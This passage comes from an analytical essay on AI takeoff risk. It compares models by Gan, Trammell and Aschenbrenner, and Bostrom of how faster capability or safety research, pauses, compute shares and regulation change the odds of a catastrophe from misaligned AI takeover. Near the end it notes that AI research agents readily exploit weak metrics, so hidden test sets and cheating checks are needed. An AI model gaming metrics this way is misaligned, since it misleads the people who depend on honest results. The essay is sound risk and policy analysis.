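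Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more positive about speed. Their basic model has only state risk, so they calculate the cumulative hazard by dividing the hazard rate at each level of technology by the speed at which the world passes through it, then adding up the results. Doubling the speed therefore halves the cumulative hazard. In their simulation of technology as a whole, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival from today, and a sudden ten-year leap forward raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because they set today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year. At the end of Gan's takeoff the hazard rate is 1.20 a month, so saving even a few weeks there matters much more.

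In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the basic result requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while policies and tools that promote safety improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5 and the safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)², the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

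### Two reasons an equal speed-up might not help

In Gan's model, a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other possibilities by making the monthly step risk proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on total step risk, as in Gan's model. If ζ is above 1, making the same progress faster is more dangerous. This could happen if a company that trains models in quick succession has less time to notice warning signs in one before starting the next.

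With ζ at 1.5, doubling the pace makes the monthly step risk 2.8 times as high for half as long, so total step risk rises by 41 percent. In Gan's scenario, doubling both kinds of research would then lower the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 75 to 73 percent. Making both ten times as fast would raise it to 90 percent. In general, an equal tenfold speed-up increases the risk if ζ is above about 1.28. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, so how far an equal speed-up can safely go is unknown.

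The other reason is that some safety learning may take the same amount of calendar time however fast research goes. Christiano worried about the period that starts when alignment problems become obvious and AI can start helping with them, and ends when failing to solve them is catastrophic. If clever ideas make AI progress very fast, this period gets shorter. AI researchers could still do the same amount of work in it, but governments, customers and company boards would have less time to respond.

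If the half of Gan's safety learning that needs no dedicated compute stays at its old monthly rate while everything else speeds up, the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent when research doubles in speed and about 75 percent when it speeds up tenfold. The benefit of spending less time at each dangerous level almost exactly cancels the loss of learning that depends on calendar time. With these numbers, Christiano's view that a general speed-up makes little difference is close to right, although this is partly a coincidence of the calibration.

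### Adding the two speeds to the hazard model

To see what happens when the speeds differ, it helps to add up hazard over levels of capability, as Gan does when comparing ways to pay for safety research. The calculation starts with D(F), the cumulative hazard that each unit of capability adds at full speed. D(F) already includes the protection from the safety knowledge that a full-speed developer has at that level. In the calibration it is

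D(F) = 0.381·9^F

so it is nine times as high at the end of the takeoff as at the start. The months at which a full-speed developer reaches each level of capability, t0(F), come from the same scenario:

t0(F) = (12/ln 2)·ln[1 + 2.03·(1 − 10^(−F))]

This gives 15.1 months for F = 0.5 and 18 months for F = 1. The speed-up factors v_C and v_S change the hazard in two ways.

- **Time at each level.** The developer passes through each level v_C times as fast. The half of D(F) that is state risk shrinks to 0.5/v_C, while the half that is step risk stays at 0.5.
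- **Knowledge at each level.** The developer reaches level F after t0(F)/v_C months. It learns v_S·σ units a month, so it arrives with σ·t0(F)·v_S/v_C units of safety knowledge, compared with σ·t0(F) at full speed. If v_S is smaller than v_C, the missing knowledge raises the hazard by a factor of e^(σ·t0(F)·(1 − v_S/v_C)).

Multiplying these effects and adding up the result from F = 0 to F = 1 gives the cumulative hazard:

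H = ∫ D(F)·[0.5/v_C + 0.5]·e^(σ·t0(F)·(1 − v_S/v_C)) dF

The ratio v_S/v_C determines how much the developer knows when it reaches each level, and v_C determines how long it stays there. If both kinds of research speed up equally, the exponential factor is 1, and the risk changes only because the developer spends less time at each level.

The table gives new calculations for six combinations, based on Gan's scenario. They assume that safety research gets its usual 5 percent share of compute and that there is no pause.

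| Capability speed (v_C) | Safety speed (v_S) | H from the 75% baseline | Chance of catastrophe, 75% baseline | Chance of catastrophe, 25% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.04 | 65% | 19% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.05 | 87% | 35% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 32% | 8% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.60 | 80% | 28% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.76 | 53% | 15% |

When only capability research doubles in speed, the developer reaches the final level after nine months with 0.78 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55. Over the whole takeoff, the missing knowledge nearly doubles the cumulative hazard, while the shorter exposure cuts it by a quarter, for a net increase of 48 percent. If capability research became infinitely fast and safety research didn't speed up, there would be no state risk and no safety knowledge, and the chance of catastrophe would be 94 percent.

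When only safety research doubles in speed, the final model still arrives on its original date, and the developer has 3.10 units of knowledge by then. This cuts the cumulative hazard by 73 percent. The effect is so large because most of the danger comes near the end of the takeoff, after more than a year of faster research.

If capability research speeds up sixfold and safety research threefold, the risk of catastrophe rises only slightly, from 75 to 80 percent. The safety speed-up is half the capability speed-up, as it is when capability research alone doubles in speed, so the developer knows equally little at each level in both cases. But the developer gets through the dangerous levels three times as fast as when capability research alone doubles, so the risk is 80 percent instead of 87.

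The 25 percent baseline comes from reducing every hazard by the same proportion. Gan notes that in 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. With the lower baseline, doubling only capability research adds ten percentage points instead of twelve, but the relative increase is much larger. Doubling only safety research removes more than two thirds of the risk.

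### The speed-up already in the baseline

Gan's full-speed scenario already includes a tenfold gain in capability research from better models and no such gain in safety research. The speed-ups in the table come on top of this. If better models helped both equally, so that safety productivity σ also rose tenfold between the first level of capability and the last, a full-speed developer would finish with 3.34 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 41 percent without any pause or change in compute shares. From the 25 percent baseline, it would fall to 10 percent.

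Much of the danger in the baseline thus comes from an assumption about which kind of research AI assistants help. Someone who accepts the rest of the calibration and expects these assistants to be as good at safety research as at capability research should start from a number lower than 75 percent. But Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent. If the project already expected AI to help with safety research, that figure would imply higher underlying dangers, and including the help wouldn't lower the total.

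### How far safety research can fall behind

The risk of catastrophe can stay at 75 percent even if safety research doesn't fully keep up. The table shows the lowest ratio that leaves the risk unchanged.

| Capability speed (v_C) | Break-even ratio (v_S/v_C) | Safety speed needed (v_S) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| No limit | 0.49 | Just under half of v_C |

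For small speed-ups, safety research has to speed up by about 0.63 percent for every 1 percent that capability research does to keep the risk from rising. This break-even ratio falls as capability research gets faster, because the developer spends less time at each level and so has less state risk. It never falls below 0.49 because step risk remains. The ratios are the same for the 25 percent baseline, since lowering every hazard by the same proportion doesn't change their relative sizes.

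The break-even ratio depends heavily on how much of the danger is state risk. When capability research doubles in speed, the ratio is 1 if there is no state risk, 0.90 if state risk is a quarter of the danger, 0.65 if it is three quarters, and 0.49 if it is all of it. If all the danger were state risk, a developer that stopped safety research and did capability research four times as fast would face about the same total risk as before, because it would get through the takeoff so quickly.

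At the other extreme, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats superintelligence purely as a step risk. The break-even ratio is then exactly 1 at any speed, so any lag in safety research raises the risk from AI. The paper also counts other dangers, such as asteroids and other new technologies, which add more risk the later superintelligence comes. Including them would bring the break-even ratio below 1, but only slightly if AI is by far the greatest danger during those years.

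The AI Futures Project estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic. At that speed-up, the break-even ratio is 0.83, so safety research would need to be about 1.4 times as fast as before. A five- to twenty-fold speed-up on crisp safety tasks would be enough if those tasks used to take up 31 to 36 percent of safety researchers' time. Matching the full 1.7-fold speed-up would require that share to be 43 to 51 percent.

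This comparison is rough because Gan's takeoff starts with AI that fully automates software engineering, and the balance between state risk and step risk could be different for today's models. But it shows why a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean AI has made the situation more dangerous. The disagreement over whether safety research keeps up matters most when the ratio is well below 0.8, or when there is little state risk to avoid.

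### Slow steps and wrong results

Waiting for training runs and people can also make the two kinds of research speed up by different amounts. In the earlier example, AI did everything except the waiting 50 times as fast, and capability research became 3.2 times as fast. The table starts from the 75 percent baseline and shows the chance of catastrophe for three values of the share of safety research time that AI can't shorten. The last column adds a 10 percent chance that all the safety knowledge is wrong and nobody notices in time.

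| Unshortened share in safety research | Safety speed (v_S) | No undetected failure | 10% chance of undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 39% | 45% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 72% | 74% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 83% | 84% |

The same AI agents, with the same skill at both kinds of research, can therefore nearly halve the risk or increase it, depending only on how long safety researchers have to wait. If waiting for frontier training runs and human review takes up 60 percent of their time, faster agents help capability research so much more than safety research that the risk is higher than it would be without them.

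The chance of undetected failure makes less difference in this example because the starting risk is so high. It matters most where the research would otherwise have helped most. With a 20 percent unshortened share, it raises the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points. With a 40 percent share, it raises it by about two and a half points, which cancels most of the small remaining gain. A 13 percent chance of undetected failure would cancel all of that gain, compared with a baseline in which human research never fails in this way. But human research can fail too, and if it also had a 10 percent chance of complete failure, the baseline risk would be 77 percent and the risk would still be slightly lower with automated research.

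Research can also lose only part of its value, which has the same effect in the formula as working more slowly. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, safety research can lose 21 percent of its reliable knowledge per step before the risk rises above the baseline. If both go ten times as fast, it can lose 44 percent. Results that transfer poorly from small models to large ones, as one method from Anthropic's agents did, could easily cause losses this large.

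### What the result takes for granted

The formula assumes that capability research goes v_C times as fast at every level. But if compute keeps doubling every six months by the calendar, a faster developer reaches each level sooner and so has fewer chips when it gets there. Gan's equations allow for this. Doubling the research speed at any given amount of compute would then shorten the takeoff from 18 months to 11.2, not to nine. If safety research also doubled in speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 58 percent instead of 65, because of the extra two months of learning. If safety research didn't speed up, the chance would still be about 87 percent.

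A more important assumption is that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Gan bases this on the hope that an AI system better than top experts could help align its successors if it is still under human control. If it can't, reaching the final level sooner may only start a period of continued danger earlier.

In another version of the model, Gan lets a fraction of the final model's state risk continue after the takeoff and shrink as safety knowledge grows. If 10 percent of it continues, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 88 percent at the original speed, 75 percent if both kinds of research double in speed, and 97 percent if only capability research does. Doubling both still helps because faster safety research also shortens the dangerous period after the takeoff.

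But the faster developer looks worse for a while if the two are compared at the same date. At month 18, the original developer has just reached the final level, while the faster one has been there for nine months. If more than about 13 percent of the final model's state risk continues, the faster developer is more likely to have caused a catastrophe by that date, even though its total risk over the following years is lower. Therefore, someone who expects governments to find a separate solution within a few years, such as an agreement to stop using the most dangerous models, could reasonably prefer the slower path.

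Continued progress would be a bigger problem. If the final level of capability is only a stage on the way to much stronger systems, each further gain adds step risk that speed can't remove. Speeding up both kinds of research equally would then bring those gains sooner without making any of them safer. The total risk would stay finite only if safety knowledge grew fast enough to make each new gain less dangerous than the last, so the outcome would depend on whether AI researchers could keep safety ahead of capability at every later stage.

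## When safety spending and pauses buy the most

Paying for human safety research today can be worthwhile even if AI agents will soon do it much faster, because dangerous models may arrive before the agents catch up. Five years of human work on one research chain would take three months for agents that go through the same steps 20 times as fast. If dangerous models arrive only one month after those agents do, the agents will have done just 20 months' worth of work, a third of what people could have finished beforehand.

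*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against counting on a quiet period in which automated researchers finish the safety work. AI abilities improve unevenly, so there may be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level research on its own and the widespread use of powerful agents. The essay also argues that safety will probably come from many layers of defence, built both before and after deployment, rather than from one brilliant idea that an AI scientist might find.

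### When later spending is better

Gan asks how a developer should spread extra safety compute over the takeoff period if it takes that compute from customers. Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the takeoff, about two months' worth. If the developer spreads the extra compute evenly, safety research gets 14.8 percent of all compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If safety research instead gets 25.8 percent for about the first 12 months and the usual 5 percent after that, the chance falls to 52 percent with the same loss of services.

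Early safety spending works better partly because knowledge gained early reduces risk for more of the dangerous period. Customers also lose the least at the start, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

Waiting becomes more attractive if safety productivity, σ, rises during the takeoff. In Gan's model, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute rises over time only while

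growth rate of σ > λ/A + G/2 − r + (μ/2)·dF/dt

Here λ is the hazard rate and A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, which new knowledge could prevent. The ratio λ/A is the proportional rate at which A shrinks. G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate on future services, and μ is the logarithm of the rise in service quality over the takeoff.

Service quality rises tenfold in the scenario, and customers' benefit grows with its square root, or 3.16-fold. Shifting safety compute later relative to customer use can therefore be worthwhile only if σ rises more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff. Its rise also has to outpace the growth of compute and the shrinking of the danger ahead. The threefold rise in one version of Gan's model is too small at every date. In a rough new calculation that spreads the danger over the takeoff, as in the full-speed scenario, the necessary rise is about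 16-fold. By that measure, even the tenfold gain that Gan assumes for capability research wouldn't justify waiting.

Automation can favor later spending only if σ grows during the takeoff. If agents make safety research ten times as fast from the first day, σ is ten times as high throughout, and early spending is still better.

The result depends on three of Gan's assumptions. First, the regulator gives services the same weight at every date. In growth models such as Aschenbrenner's, by contrast, people value extra consumption less as they get richer, which favours spending more on safety later. Second, the danger ends with the takeoff, so knowledge gained near the end can reduce little of the risk. Third, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety research, not the amount.

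This last assumption is the hardest to accept for automated research, where more chips mean more agents or faster ones. If the compute-dependent half of learning grew with the square root of total compute, compute growth would cancel out of the condition, and a tenfold rise in σ would probably be enough to favour waiting in the early months.

The developer could also take the extra compute from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, so a point of compute taken from capability research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. The longer exposure would outweigh the extra time if safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

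### Learning first, then developing

Gan's learn-then-replay plan is the extreme case of early safety spending. For up to a year, the developer uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then follows its original development path, delayed by the length of the learning period. The developer's compute quadruples in a year, so after a full year of learning, the same path takes one eighth of its compute instead of half.

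The strictest version also puts all the leftover compute into safety research. It meets the risk ceiling only if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. At that minimum, Gan finds an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed level, the chance is 2 percent.

Customers lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years, but they get nothing for the first 30 months. Gan's model assumes that compute keeps doubling during those months, which a company without customers would struggle to pay for.

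A regulator who knew that safety research was at least as productive as assumed in the scenario could choose a milder plan. The developer would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This plan reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Better evidence about that productivity could therefore cut customers' loss of services by about two thirds.

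Faster safety research would shorten the learning period. If safety kept only its usual 5 percent share during the replay, the developer would need about 13.5 months of learning at the assumed productivity, but it has only a year. If safety research ran twice as fast and capability research didn't speed up, 3.5 months would be enough. At a little over three times the speed, the developer could skip the learning period. These figures are new calculations from Gan's formula.

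### Early and late pauses

Each month of a pause prevents some future danger and adds some danger now. Gan writes the net gain as

m·A − w

where m is the safety knowledge a month of the pause adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly state risk of the current model. At the start of the takeoff, a developer that moves its capability compute into safety gains about 0.186 units of knowledge a month. There is 1.386 of hazard ahead and w is only 0.002, so the first month removes about 0.255 from the cumulative hazard. The gain shrinks as the takeoff goes on and turns negative after month 16.7. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little danger is left to prevent.

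Later pauses look better if stronger models make safety research more productive or if early knowledge becomes obsolete. Gan compares twelve-month pauses on this basis, in each case starting from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Safety productivity at the end of the takeoff | Knowledge kept over the takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, starting in the best month |
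|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both things happen, and then by just three percentage points. Someone unsure which row is right loses little by pausing early.

A pause can also come too late. Suppose that productivity triples, half the knowledge fades and a regulator caps the hazard rate at 0.15 a month. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy the cap. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one starts after the hazard rate has already passed the cap. The regulator would have to recognise this window of just over two months while it was open.

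Compression changes how long a pause has to last. The table shows the length needed, for a pause at the start of the takeoff, to bring the chance of catastrophe down to 15 percent. The calculation is new and combines Gan's formula for pauses with the two speed-up factors.

| Capability speed (v_C) | Safety speed (v_S) | Risk without a pause | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 12 months |
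| 2 | 1 | 87% | 14 months |
| 2 | 2 | 65% | 5 months |
| 6 | 3 | 80% | 4 months |
| 10 | 10 | 53% | Less than 4 weeks |

Even where safety research falls behind, as in the table row with speeds of six and three, a pause takes a third as long as before. Shorter pauses matter because companies may be only a few months ahead of their rivals. Finnveden similarly converts one month of lead into 15 months of serial research. But the table assumes that all safety learning speeds up. If the most important results need human review or frontier training runs that take months, the pause has to last at least that long.

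### Bostrom's case for pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) comes closer to recommending that people wait for better AI before they pause. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes they could expect 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Every year of delay means that more people die before they can benefit, but it also gives safety researchers time to make the launch less risky.

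In his simplest model, the best time to launch is

t = (1/r)·ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

where p0 is the chance of catastrophe from launching now, r is the rate at which safety research lowers it, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If p0 is 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk per year of safety research | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
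|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The case for launching early is stronger when safety research is either slow, because waiting achieves little, or fast, because the work is soon done. If AI made the research in the 10 percent row ten times as fast, the best wait would fall from 9.4 years to 2.9 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 2 percent.

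Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can probe it directly and use it as a research assistant. He expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists, and in some it is even worth hurrying towards AGI to reach the windfall sooner.

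This seems to contradict Gan's finding that early pauses are usually best, but the two use different starting points. Gan's takeoff begins with AI that already automates software engineering, so an early pause there may come after much of the period that Bostrom would hurry through. They disagree more about how dangerous it is to keep a powerful system without releasing it. In Bostrom's main model, the risk of an AI catastrophe comes entirely at launch, so a developer can keep a finished system in the laboratory without adding to that risk. In Gan's, state risk keeps accruing while the developer waits, which is why late pauses eventually do more harm than good. Bostrom does consider that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous during the pause, and he recommends a shorter pause as a result.

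His results also depend on whose interests count. If future generations counted too, a longer wait for a small reduction in extinction risk could be worthwhile. In his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse timing from that perspective too but left it out because of length.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again. A government ban might move development into secret or military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends.

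In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if the developer learns nothing during the pause and resumes with all the compute it has gained. The risk falls because the developer then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. Bostrom's worry is also justified if ζ, the exponent that links speed to monthly step risk, is well above 1.

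### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the same problem as a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI speeds up the research that produces stronger AI. In the safety loop, AI helps people align new systems, evaluate their risks and hold back development when necessary. He is most frightened by situations in which the capability loop suddenly accelerates, so that people need a great deal of safety work very quickly and can't do it without AI.

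His essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems can dramatically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity. He isn't sure such a period will occur, and is even less sure that it would last. In Gan's scenario, if the sweet spot ran from one half to three quarters of the way through the capability range, a developer moving at full speed would pass through it in about two months. Most of the value of being able to pause might come from making those two months longer.

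The capability loop probably reinforces itself more strongly than the safety loop, because better capability research produces an AI system that does the next round of research faster. Better alignment research produces a system that people can trust more, which speeds up the next round only if lack of trust was slowing it down. The safety loop therefore depends on the capability loop for much of its speed, and on people choosing to use that speed on safety.

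This dependence supports a common argument for racing, that stronger models will bring better alignment research sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that models must also stay at the frontier long enough to do the research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation has half as long to work on safety before a stronger one replaces it. Less safety research is then complete when models reach each level of capability.

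In the hazard model, this means v_C doubles but v_S doesn't, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 87 percent. The argument is weaker if the extra speed comes from agents that also do safety research. Each generation then has half the time but does more in it, and the break-even ratio for a doubling of v_C is 0.79. But a company in a close race has strong reasons to put those agents on capability research.

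Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. Developers use dangerous-capability tests and alignment audits to decide when to hold a model back. If competition makes holding back impossible, faster agents will only find the danger sooner.

### Rules for slowing down

Regulation could give companies that ability. The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. Gan tested similar rules, each set to delay development by up to a year, in ten versions of the hazard model that differ in how safety research works.

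| Proposal | Example | Change in the chance of catastrophe in Gan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No work on stronger models | Down 21 to 68 points |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Down 15 to 71 points |
| Older models for AI research | At least nine months old | From down 36 to up 12 points |
| Cap on risk | 1% per company per month | From down 74 to up 24 points |

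Gan's version of the pause moves the freed compute into safety research. The AI Futures Project would send it all to customers, at least initially, because that is easier to enforce. In Gan's baseline, sending it all to customers would mean learning goes at half its usual speed, instead of more than twice its usual speed.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap if competent assessors can enforce it. Fixed compute shares add time mostly early in the takeoff, and the group would rather have it late, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's tests, rules that slow development late are less reliable, but they work well when safety research becomes more productive with stronger models or more compute, or when danger continues after the takeoff. People who expect automated researchers to transform safety work therefore have more reason to favor the cap than people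 who expect only modest help.

Requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety gives them an incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so that competitors would share any benefit from disguised capability work. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations. The group would set the minimum at about 5 percent at first, learn which exceptions researchers need, and raise it to about 25 percent if the rule produces safety progress without much capability progress.

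The group is confident that aggressive slowing should start around when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members disagree about whether to start today, but all support moderate trials now, such as a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent. These trials would give regulators and auditors practice before the fast period, when a few months of confusion could use up most of the available time.

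### What to buy before the agents arrive

Early safety spending helps most when it funds work that the agents will be slow to do or that they need before they can start. Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, two to work out what to measure and eight to run the experiments. Agents will later run the experiments 50 times as fast but won't speed up the first part. If people spend the two years before the agents arrive working out what to measure, the agents can finish in about two months. If people instead spend those years on experiments that don't depend on that choice, the rest of the programme will still take just over two years.

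In Anthropic's two experiments, people supplied the metrics, and the agents improved their scores within days. Developing metrics for failures that nobody can measure yet would give later agents more problems to work on. This investment includes hidden test sets and checks for cheating, because agents will readily exploit a weak metric.

Evaluation methods also take time to build. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on finished human research. This requires projects with reliable conclusions that the agents haven't seen, and people have to complete those projects first. Better measurements of how much safety research lowers the hazard would help regulators too, as the difference between losing 13 and 4.1 percent of services showed.

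Funding conceptual work is riskier. A sound definition of honesty or scheming could save agents from years of work on the wrong problem, but a definition based on today's models may not fit stronger ones. Funding several unrelated approaches reduces the chance that every later result depends on the same mistake. Keeping some money in reserve also makes sense, in case agents turn out to be good at conceptual work too.

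A safety organisation that saves its budget for the takeoff may be unable to buy compute then because others have already reserved the hardware. According to an Anthropic filing cited by Gan, the company gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. The safety organisation could instead pay early for an option on future capacity, or negotiate a guaranteed share of a developer's compute.

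A guarantee of compute for safety research needs outside enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to reports that OpenAI never gave its alignment team the 20 percent of compute it had pledged in 2023. If a contract required safety compute to grow with a company's total compute, and auditors could check this, the company would find it harder to back out just when safety research became most productive.
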